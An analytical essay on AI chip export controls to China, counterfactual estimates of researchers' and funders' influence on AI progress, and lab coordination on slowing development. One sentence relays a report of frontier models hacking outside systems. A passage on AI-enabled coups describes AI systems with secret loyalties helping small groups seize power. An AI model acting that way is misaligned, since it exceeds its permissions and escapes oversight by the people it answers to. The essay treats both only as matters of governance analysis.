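Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These shares overstate the difference between the two countries' developers to the extent that Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

China would have had far fewer chips if the controls had stopped all smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s through 2025, about a third of the country's total. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records give some independent support. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

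Huawei is the main domestic substitute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, it has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, which may overstate their actual performance. This happened after Nvidia's official exports paused when the United States tightened controls on the H20, another chip for the Chinese market.

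But Huawei has replaced Nvidia only in a market that Nvidia had largely lost. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028, because Nvidia's output is growing quickly. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

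### Why the lag doesn't measure the policy

Every model to top the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap was still within that range in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind and predicted that Moonshot would need about 8.6 months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

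China's lag has not clearly grown over four years of controls. This could mean that the controls had no effect, or that they prevented China from catching up. Epoch's record is not enough to tell which, because it begins after the first controls and so contains no period without them.

A simple calculation shows what else we would need to know. Suppose two countries use equally good methods, but the follower has only a fraction 1/g of the leader's computing power. Let r be the factor by which each country's effective computing power (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) grows in a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

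lag in years = log g / log r

If the gap is tenfold and growth is tenfold a year, the lag is 12 months. If the gap would have been fivefold without export controls, the lag would have been about 8.4 months, and the controls account for the other 3.6. The measured lag alone doesn't show how much of it is due to the controls.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the effect of enforcement. If smuggled chips are a third of China's total, removing them without replacement would make the gap 1.5 times as large, which adds about two months to the lag at the same growth rate. The effect would be larger if growth were slower. This estimate is also uncertain because the amount of smuggling is uncertain.

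Epoch's projection for Huawei isolates the effect of a different part of the policy, the restriction on foreign memory. It estimates how many chips Huawei can make, and converting that into months of model capability would require a further assumption about who would use the chips.

The hardest thing to estimate is how much computing power Chinese labs would have bought without export controls. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Their lower revenue could explain much of the gap in computing power even if there were no controls. But a chip shortage also lowers revenue, because a company with too few chips can't serve as many paying customers, and the largest Chinese technology companies could pay for chips with money from their other businesses.

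Distillation and American labs' unreleased models shorten the observed lag. The lag also reflects only each country's best models, not how many copies of them it can run. The number of copies will matter more as AI does more of the research. Epoch AI points out that labs with more chips can run more AI researchers, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

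### Whether the controls will keep working

Anthropic is among the controls' strongest supporters. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that the controls hold back, so it has an interest in the policy. It has also given up revenue by refusing to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership.

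As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang argued for selling chips to China so that Chinese developers would keep relying on American technology and Huawei would not have the market to itself. Huawei's rise fits his prediction, and so do the efficient training methods of DeepSeek, which had good reason to save on chips. Neither has closed the gap with the United States so far, because Huawei makes too few chips and American labs can copy any method that DeepSeek publishes.

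Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is much less certain about the longer run, because China's odds of catching up in chip production rise with time. If the controls lead China to build a better chip industry than it otherwise would have, they increase the American lead now but reduce it later. That tradeoff is good for the United States if the most important AI systems arrive by 2030, but possibly bad if they arrive in 2040.

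China can also retaliate by restricting exports of its own hard-to-replace inputs. It had suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new chip rule, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

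So far the controls have mostly affected who has advanced AI. They have not delayed its first arrival, because American companies have always been first. They could delay it indirectly, though, by giving those companies enough of a lead to slow down without being overtaken.

### What an American slowdown would achieve alone

If the United States is seven months ahead and slows to half speed while China continues as before, China draws level after 14 months. By then, the United States is seven months behind its original schedule. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 28 months, but the delay is again seven months. Spreading the slowdown over a longer period doesn't increase the total delay possible before the United States loses its lead.

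This assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. If American labs stopped completely, Chinese labs would have to advance on their own. The lag formula, with r as China's own growth rate, then gives the time they would need to reach the Americans' last level. The growth rates here are only illustrative.

| Yearly growth in China's effective computing power | Time to catch up from a tenfold gap | Time to catch up from a fifteenfold gap |
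|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 12 months | 14 months |
| Fivefold | 17 months | 20 months |
| Threefold | 25 months | 30 months |

Ending smuggling, which in the earlier example widens the gap from tenfold to fifteenfold, adds two to five months. Slowing China's growth from tenfold to threefold a year adds more than a year. If these figures are roughly right, controls help a pause most by limiting what China can add during it. China could shorten all the times in the table by stealing an American model.

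Whether that is enough time depends on how much safety work remains. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is longer than the measured lag but achievable under the more favourable rows. In September he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. His plan includes coordination with China, but his November essay concentrates on American legislation and says "with the right choices" the risks can be made very small. He rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

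Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown is probably sufficient, though Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. The AI Futures Project disagrees because it thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI systems helping with the research. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the group concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. The two sides disagree less about the size of the lead than about how close researchers are to knowing how to align a superintelligent system. Tighter controls and an American slowdown might be enough if researchers need one more year, but no plausible export policy would extend the lead enough if they need ten.

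Tighter controls could make an agreement harder to reach. Beijing dismissed Amodei's September proposals as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). But the controls have not ended the talks. Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). On November 19, the day the remote-access rule took effect, the two leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). The dispute over chips remained unresolved.

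The controls may have given China a reason to negotiate. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that China needs to stop "this spiral of additional export controls". The United States could offer to relax the controls in return for limits on AI development that both countries can verify, though it would have less protection if China broke the agreement. The safety channel and the guardrails are not known to limit how fast either country develops AI.

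If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead, while looking for ways to slow China down. Export controls would then determine how slowly the United States could go.

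## What researchers and funders report about their own influence

Trade records and release dates can't show who else wanted to run a project or which other investors would have paid for it. The people involved sometimes know, but they usually describe what they did and what followed, and seldom say in any detail what would have happened without them. Those who do are guessing, and often have reasons to favour one answer. Someone who regrets speeding up AI may find it comforting to think that others would have done the same, while someone raising money for a safety project has to argue that others wouldn't do the work. Lab employees usually own shares in the company they are describing. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed, according to 80,000 Hours'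 *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). Former employees' public statements from that period probably leave out some of their criticism. 80,000 Hours discloses that its own largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

### Paul Christiano on learning from human feedback

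Christiano's account is unusually useful because he quantified his own effect. He worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce outputs they would rate highly. He hoped RLHF would be a first step towards harder alignment methods, but OpenAI also used it to build ChatGPT.

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), two months after ChatGPT came out. In a footnote added much later, he made what he called a wild guess about the effect of his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020. He thought it put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but not in the top ten. He estimated that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward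 by a few days. The last two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

The estimate is low partly because he thought others would have used RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought a simpler method, training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well.

Oliver Habryka, who revived the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He said that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up RLHF, and he didn't count it because many of the same people had moved there from OpenAI. Another commenter replied that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would help commercialise AI.

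The project's history gives both of them some support. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving started a larger team to apply the method to language models. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind and led the team until he left in 2021, and Jan Leike then took over. Each had a capable successor, so none of them looks essential. But they were all safety researchers at one company, and if the whole group had refused the work, finding a replacement could have taken much longer.

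Christiano and Habryka also argued about the release of ChatGPT, which Habryka thought had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano objected that if every event of similar importance had an effect that large, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment. This was corrected later in the discussion, because the variances of independent causes add up, not their effects. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Many people can therefore claim a sizeable influence on the same outcome without contradicting one another.

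The gap narrowed once Habryka explained that he was counting $10 billion out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano then estimated that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go disproportionately to companies trying to build AGI and saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. Both figures are compatible with the earlier estimate that OpenAI brought the first mass-market chatbot forward by about four months, since a product can arrive months early without bringing powerful AI forward by as much.

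Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have been about as influential if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of using RLHF.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon provided a partial test. Habryka believed, based on another commenter's guess, that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable. If the guess was right, the nearest alternative to RLHF was much worse than Christiano had supposed. But Habryka also predicted that Microsoft would have to fix the chatbot with RLHF. A company with a failing product and a known remedy is the kind of substitute Christiano had in mind, although Microsoft knew of the remedy because OpenAI had already developed it.

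Habryka worried less about the lost weeks than about ChatGPT drawing Google and Microsoft into the race. He considered them less careful than the leading labs at the time, and thought their involvement would make AI harder to regulate. That would be a character effect, which Christiano's estimate in days does not include.

### Whether to take a job that speeds up AI

Before 80,000 Hours wrote its career review, it asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risks should take a job that advances AI capabilities. It published the 11 replies as *Anonymous advice*. Anonymity let the experts speak more freely, but readers can't check which of them worked for a lab.

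Three of the experts strongly opposed most such work, and two thought people worried too much about it. The rest wanted to know more about the job. Much of their disagreement came from different views of how much one person adds. One expert noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more would increase the field by a six-thousandth. Another argued that the field is small and that its best researchers each account for a large amount of progress.

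If powerful AI needs ten more years of work by 6,000 equally productive researchers, adding one more brings it forward by about 15 hours. Adding someone 100 times as productive brings it forward by two months. Both figures are too high if the newcomer displaces somebody else, as the elasticity argument suggests, or if each additional researcher contributes less than the last. The expert who cited NeurIPS added that the argument is no excuse for large labs or funders.

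The experts also disagreed about how much the time matters. One imagined an alignment problem that takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study and ten years with it, in a world that can survive for only five years after someone builds AGI. Researchers could do half the work in those five years, so they would need ten years before AGI to do the other half. Each year that AGI arrived sooner than that would leave a twentieth of the problem unsolved. The NeurIPS expert thought that losing time now matters little for safety compared with having concerned people in good positions later.

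Several respondents said the answer depends on what the worker does with the results. One expert singled out work on the bottlenecks to AGI, such as training large models more efficiently, but thought it mattered less if other people were doing something very similar. Another summed up their rule as "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." This expert would accept a job only at a company that neither pushes the frontier nor publishes its advances, since published advances spill over to every lab.

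In its review, substantially updated in August 2024, 80,000 Hours rejects the excuse that someone else would do the job. It repeats Todd's point about weaker runners-up and argues that high salaries and fast hiring suggest labs are short of talent. It adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight. Christiano's reply to Ben Kuhn also applies here: not knowing how replaceable a worker is doesn't make them irreplaceable.

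The review recommends considering jobs in safety research, information security and some kinds of policy, even at a company that is making things more dangerous overall. It advises against most other jobs, including sales, fundraising and research on more powerful models, unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders. It also reports that some companies have suggested other roles to people who applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risk.

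### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, left in late 2025 to help Anthropic design Claude's character. He did so even though he puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits and thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He believes the only workable justification for trying to build it is that someone else may do so anyway.

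He nevertheless thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a frontier company can study the most advanced models, set an example for the industry and warn the public credibly. He likes the AI industry less when he imagines it without Anthropic. He cautions that the comparison has to include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which people often overlook. He also thinks his own job could be worth doing even if the company as a whole were harmful.

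Others argue that nobody worried about AI risk should join a frontier lab in any role, because safety work makes models more useful and easier to sell, as RLHF did, and can give a company an excuse to keep going. Colleagues and pay may also gradually change what a new employee believes. One of the 11 experts had seen people at labs come to think that alignment would be fairly easy, and suspected that this was partly motivated reasoning. Carlsmith acknowledges these pressures. He accepted shares in Anthropic for now, partly to donate some of the money, but concedes that they give him a conflict of interest.

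This dispute is only partly about replaceability, which works differently in different jobs. An engineer who refuses to make a lab's models more capable changes little about what the lab builds if many others are ready to do the same work. If Carlsmith had refused, Anthropic would still have decided what character to give Claude, probably on the same schedule, but somebody with other values might have done the work. Who takes the job matters most when it involves a lot of discretion and the next candidate disagrees with the first. Similarly, the deaths of star scientists changed the content of research more than its volume.

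A safety researcher may be more replaceable at Anthropic than elsewhere. Carlsmith grants that the company already employs a large share of the people who worry about AI risk, which makes the runner-up for a safety job there more likely to think much as he does. At a lab that attracts few such people, the runner-up is less likely to share the concern. But a lone safety researcher may also have less power to change what that lab does.

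### What Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI bought

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and took joint responsibility for overseeing its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, not the money. Karnofsky would visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. The foundation thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI could well have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk.

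OpenAI and Open Philanthropy already had close ties. Dario Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI and were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. The foundation disclosed all of this.

Critics later said the grant had sped up AI. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of the foundation's giving, considered it effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. Without it, he thought, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019, though its other backers might have given more instead. He hoped the grant had slowed AI down, but didn't say how confident he was that it had.

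One critic in the same discussion compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract investors. Under this analogy, the value of $30 million depends on how much money the lab already has.

| Other money available | Chance of success without the grant | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% |
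| $100 million | 63% | 73% |
| $1 billion | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Moskovitz replied that OpenAI's original backers had promised up to $1 billion, which it could in theory have drawn on. He also thought the comparison was wrong. He had been on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, where investors put in money because they liked the story and saw smaller signs of progress, without waiting for a major success. But the money for OpenAI was only promised, and by early 2018 OpenAI was looking for more funders to pay for staff and computing power.

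If Moskovitz is right that the money was easy to replace, the grant did little harm by speeding OpenAI up, but it also gave Open Philanthropy little leverage. By his account, Sam Altman offered the board seat as a friendly invitation, not in exchange for money that OpenAI badly needed. Karnofsky's influence would then have depended on persuasion. Moskovitz says Karnofsky kept attention on safety and governance and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz doesn't name a decision that Karnofsky changed, but he was unsure what he could legally make public.

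Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the grant's real value to OpenAI was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the $30 million grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Many investors could have supplied the money, but hardly anyone else could have credibly told people worried about AI risk that OpenAI deserved their support. If the endorsement helped OpenAI recruit these people or softened their criticism, Moskovitz's estimate of the money's effect leaves out part of the grant's effect.

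### Jaan Tallinn's attempt to displace careless money

Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, invested in AI companies because he thought AI was dangerous. He told Semafor in 2023 that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*).

If an AI start-up will raise a fixed sum whoever pays, a concerned investor can replace an indifferent one, giving the company a more careful owner without speeding up its development of AI. If the start-up would otherwise have raised less, the concerned investor's money speeds it up. Even when the sum is fixed, the indifferent investor still has money to spend and may put it into a rival.

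Responding to a claim in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn pointed out that he had joined only DeepMind's second and third main funding rounds and had ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He was on its board. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. He told Semafor that he had mixed feelings about that investment because he liked the company's focus on safety but thought that creating another lab was "proliferation".

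By 2023 he considered the plan a failure. The Future of Life Institute, a charity he co-founded, had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign it. In April 2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu, in *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, that he had played no direct part in Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model. He said the board had grown, each investor had less of a say, and events moved too fast to follow from Estonia. He did not think he could make any of the companies act against its wishes. He had turned down a seat on Anthropic's board because he feared a conflict of interest with his campaigning, so his experience doesn't show how much an investor with a board seat could achieve.

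Tallinn also told Hsu that Hassabis had once planned to build a comfortable lead at DeepMind and then use it to make AI safer. The plan stopped working once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared. Tallinn had backed both DeepMind and Anthropic, so he had helped fund one of the companies that reduced DeepMind's lead. His admission that his strategy failed is more credible than a claim of success would be, because it doesn't help his reputation as an investor in safety. But it is still only his judgement, since he can't know how Anthropic would have behaved if its first large funding round had come from investors with no interest in safety.

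### When money is replaceable

If a company raises $100 million from ten equal investors and one leaves, the other nine can cover the loss by each investing 11 per cent more. When a charity loses a donor who gave $6 million of its $10 million budget, the remaining donors have to give two and a half times as much. The investors also expect to profit from filling the gap, whereas the charity's donors gain nothing for themselves.

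In 2017, Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding because OpenAI had other large sources of money, and said that this was less true of the other groups it supported in the field. Later that year it gave one of those groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017). That was an eighth of the OpenAI grant, but it may well have made more difference to whether the work happened.

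More recent figures are rough and come from Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-written reference site. Its page *Dustin Moskovitz* calls Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, the largest individual funders of AI safety, with about $336 million given through Open Philanthropy, which spent about $50 million on the field in 2024. *Jaan Tallinn* puts Tallinn's giving that year at $51 million, of which about $44 million (86 per cent) went to AI safety. If these figures are right, Open Philanthropy supplied a little over half of the AI safety funding that it and Tallinn gave in 2024.

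Its share of the field's funding depends on what counts as safety work. Tallinn thinks the world spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, compared with about $1 trillion on AI infrastructure. Out of $1 billion, $50 million would be 5 per cent, but that total presumably includes what labs spend on their own safety teams. If independent groups, which can't get money from a lab's customers, had only $150 million between them, $50 million would be a third of their funding.

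The number of donors can also change quickly. According to the wiki entry *Jaan Tallinn*, the blog Astral Codex Ten once wrote that Open Philanthropy, Tallinn, Elon Musk and others would fight to fund a really good alignment charity. Any one of them was then replaceable. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its charitable fund disappeared. Moskovitz later wrote that his foundation was giving too little to reduce existential risks, partly for that reason, and that he would love to find new large donors. The remaining funders evidently had not yet made up the whole loss.

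The same blog post shows how a large donor can matter even to charities it turns down. If a promising alignment charity asked for money, the post's author would wonder why an experienced foundation had not already funded it. When smaller donors reason like this, a charity rejected by the largest donor also loses some of the money they would have given, so they are poor substitutes for that donor.

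Anthropic's employees may become the next large group of donors, since some have pledged part of their shares to charity and the company matches such gifts. Their donations would make the field less dependent on any one person's decisions. But Tallinn and Moskovitz were among Anthropic's original investors, so a sharp fall in the company's value could leave several of the field's main donors with less to give at once.

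## Whether having few decision-makers gives each one unusual power

A few donors supply much of the money for independent AI safety work, and only a few companies have the chips, staff and money to build the most capable models. This suggests that each of these actors has unusual power. For the companies, the argument is that a few people control each one, and some of their decisions, such as whose orders a very powerful system will follow, may be impossible to undo. Each of their decisions would therefore carry far more weight than an ordinary business decision.

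This leverage argument is an inference from what a small group can do together to what each member can do alone. If three labs could each do the others' work, they might together determine the future of AI and still each be powerless alone.

### Whether this is an unusually influential time

The broadest version of the argument is about a whole era. Parfit thought we live during "the hinge of history", a dangerous and decisive period that humanity will survive if it acts wisely over the next few centuries. MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, made the idea precise enough to test by measuring a time's influence as the good a person can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then instead of investing them for later. He asked whether people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, if civilisation goes on to settle other stars.

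One reason to think so is what he calls the Value Lock-In view, that people will soon invent a technology that lets them keep their values in force indefinitely. He associates it with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligence. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If it did, its goals would determine what happens to all the resources humanity could ever reach, and the people who built it would matter more than almost anyone else in history.

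MacAskill considers it very unlikely that we are among the most influential people ever to live. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, the chance is one in 100 million. Even then, the evidence would have to favour the claim by a factor of about ten million to raise its probability to one in ten. He thinks informal arguments about future technology are far weaker than that.

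He adds that anyone who seems to be living at the most important moment in history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. He cites Li Si, who urged the ruler of the ancient Chinese state of Qin to conquer its rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin went on to unite China, so Li Si was right that the moment was important, even if he exaggerated how rare it was.

MacAskill also expects later generations to be able to do more good because they will know more. A well-educated European in 1600 was unaware of most threats to humanity's long-term future and held many moral beliefs that we now reject. MacAskill thinks that person should have passed any charitable money on to us, and that we may have the same reason to pass ours on to our descendants.

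He thinks the best evidence on the other side is the speed of economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times its present output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow down, which makes the present unusual. A period of rapid invention is also more likely to include the inventions that matter most. But this doesn't show that the present matters more than some other century in the next few thousand years.

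Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's calculation assumes humanity will survive, although many people call this era critical because humanity might not survive it. If the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, a randomly chosen person has a one in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. If there is a 10 per cent chance that this generation is the last, the overall chance is at least one in 77,000, which is about 13 trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure. Mogensen also points out that MacAskill's evidence from history mostly shows that we are more influential than earlier people. That is itself a claim to be unusual, which MacAskill's own reasoning would make improbable at the outset.

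Mogensen's correction seems right, and it removes the main reason for dismissing the leverage argument in advance. But not everyone in a critical era is powerful. MacAskill notes that a farmer in the Central African Republic may lack access to the opportunities that make a time influential, so the question has to be about particular people as well as particular times.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

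MacAskill's later work is closer to the leverage argument. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then face one consequential and hard-to-reverse decision after another, including ones about new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI. An overview with the same title from Forethought, their research organisation, adds that existing institutions work too slowly for this and that there would be no time for trial and error. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are possible only if people start on them beforehand.

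If this is right, influence goes to whoever holds office when the decisions come up, and to those who wrote the rules earlier. It also becomes harder to replace a decision-maker in time. If a board takes up to a year to remove a bad chief executive, the damage is limited in an ordinary year but could be far greater in a year with decades of progress.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which presents work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a small group seize control of a country, even an established democracy. It says the people most likely to do this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. It lists three things that would raise the risk: AI workers loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to abilities such as weapons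 development, strategic planning and hacking.

Loyal AI workers are dangerous because they would free leaders from depending on people who can refuse to cooperate. OpenAI's board could not keep Sam Altman out in 2023 because nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. If AI systems had done most of the staff's work, whoever controlled those systems could have ignored the threat. Generals depend on soldiers and presidents on civil servants in the same way, and both would lose this limit on their power if AI replaced those people. This part of the leverage argument is therefore a forecast that a few individuals will become more powerful as AI replaces the people around them, and it doesn't show that they already have such power.

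### Who controls the companies and their chips

Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. This gives the American government considerable leverage, but it is weaker evidence that the labs have power, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If chips were too scarce for a lab to rent as many elsewhere, a cloud company would do serious damage by cutting it off. More organisations could therefore stop a frontier project than run one.

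Control of the companies themselves is concentrated, though in different ways. The table shows the position in early 2026, before Anthropic's stock market debut.

| Company | Who has the most power over the board |
|---|---|
| Google | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together have just over half of the votes in its parent company |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61 per cent of the votes |
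| xAI | Elon Musk, who has most of the votes in its parent company, SpaceX |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares and can choose a majority of the directors |
| Nvidia | Its shareholders, among whom chief executive Jensen Huang owns less than 4 per cent |

Zuckerberg and Musk can each outvote all the other shareholders at their companies, and Google's founders can do the same if they vote together. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive answers to a board that somebody else appoints. This is a check only if the board can use its power, and OpenAI's board could not in 2023. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the powers of its trust without the trustees' consent.

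Executives also make important decisions that never reach a board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In the same week, however, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and a company that has to raise that much can't ignore what its investors want, regardless of who controls the votes.

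The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 shows most clearly how few people are involved. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that those who signed it with Donald Trump included Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor what its frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent board committee would provide further checks.

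The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

Six people could therefore commit most of America's frontier AI industry to an agreement in a single day. No Chinese developer took part, and neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. The accord is good evidence that the group is small enough to coordinate, but weaker evidence that any one member has unusual power, because the other five could have signed almost the same text without that person.

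### What one lab can do and what three can do

Suppose three equally capable labs would each reach a dangerous capability in 12 months, and a fourth developer would get there in 24. If two of the three labs hold back, the remaining one takes 13 months, because it has less of the others' work to learn from.

| Labs that hold back | First arrival | Delay added by the last lab to hold back |
|---|---|---|
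| None | Month 12 | |
| One | Month 12 | None |
| Two | Month 13 | 1 month |
| All three | Month 24 | 11 months |

Together the three labs can delay the capability by a year. A lab that holds back alone causes no delay, but the same lab would add 11 months if the other two had already stopped. Only the other labs' behaviour differs between the two cases, not the lab's size or skill. Gan's estimate that one lab's restraint achieves 27 per cent of what a common rule would is a milder version of the same pattern.

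A lab usually has to decide without knowing what the others will do. If each of the other two will hold back with probability p, independently of the other, then restraint by the lab causes an average delay, in months, of

2p(1 − p) × 1 + p² × 11

| Chance that each other lab holds back | Chance that both do | Average delay from one more lab's restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9 days |
| 50% | 25% | 3.3 months |
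| 90% | 81% | 9.1 months |

Having few decision-makers makes each one more powerful, provided that the others might cooperate. If each of the other labs is independently 50 per cent likely to hold back, a lab in a group of three has a 25 per cent chance of being the last one whose restraint is needed. The chance is about 3 per cent in a group of six and 0.2 per cent in a group of ten. If the others are certain to race, a lab with two rivals can delay the capability no more than a lab with nine.

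One lab can also make the others more likely to cooperate. Suppose each of the three labs would accept a joint delay, but none will stop first. Lab A drafts an agreement that takes effect only when all three have signed, so B and C lose nothing by signing if another lab refuses. If all three sign, the capability arrives in month 24 instead of month 12. A's proposal causes that 12-month delay if nobody else would have made one, even though A could not have delayed the capability by stopping alone.

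The lab that starts an agreement can be replaceable too. If lab B would otherwise have circulated the same text two months after lab A did, the labs would still have signed it in time, and A's proposal would not have changed the date.

When an agreement needs every lab's signature, each lab can also veto it. Once A and B have signed, C alone decides whether the delay happens. This power favours whichever lab cares least about slowing down, since that lab can demand concessions or refuse to sign. A government can remove the veto by making the delay compulsory. It may also be a better host for talks than a rival company, because competitors who meet to agree on limits risk breaking competition law. Gan notes that even the accord's plan for regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

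Even acting together, the three labs can't delay the capability by more than their lead over the fourth developer, so short leads limit the group's power as well as each lab's.

### A lead that compounds

The three labs in the example are interchangeable, but real labs may not stay that way. If AI speeds up AI research, a lab that is slightly ahead has better AI systems to do its research, which could help it pull further ahead.

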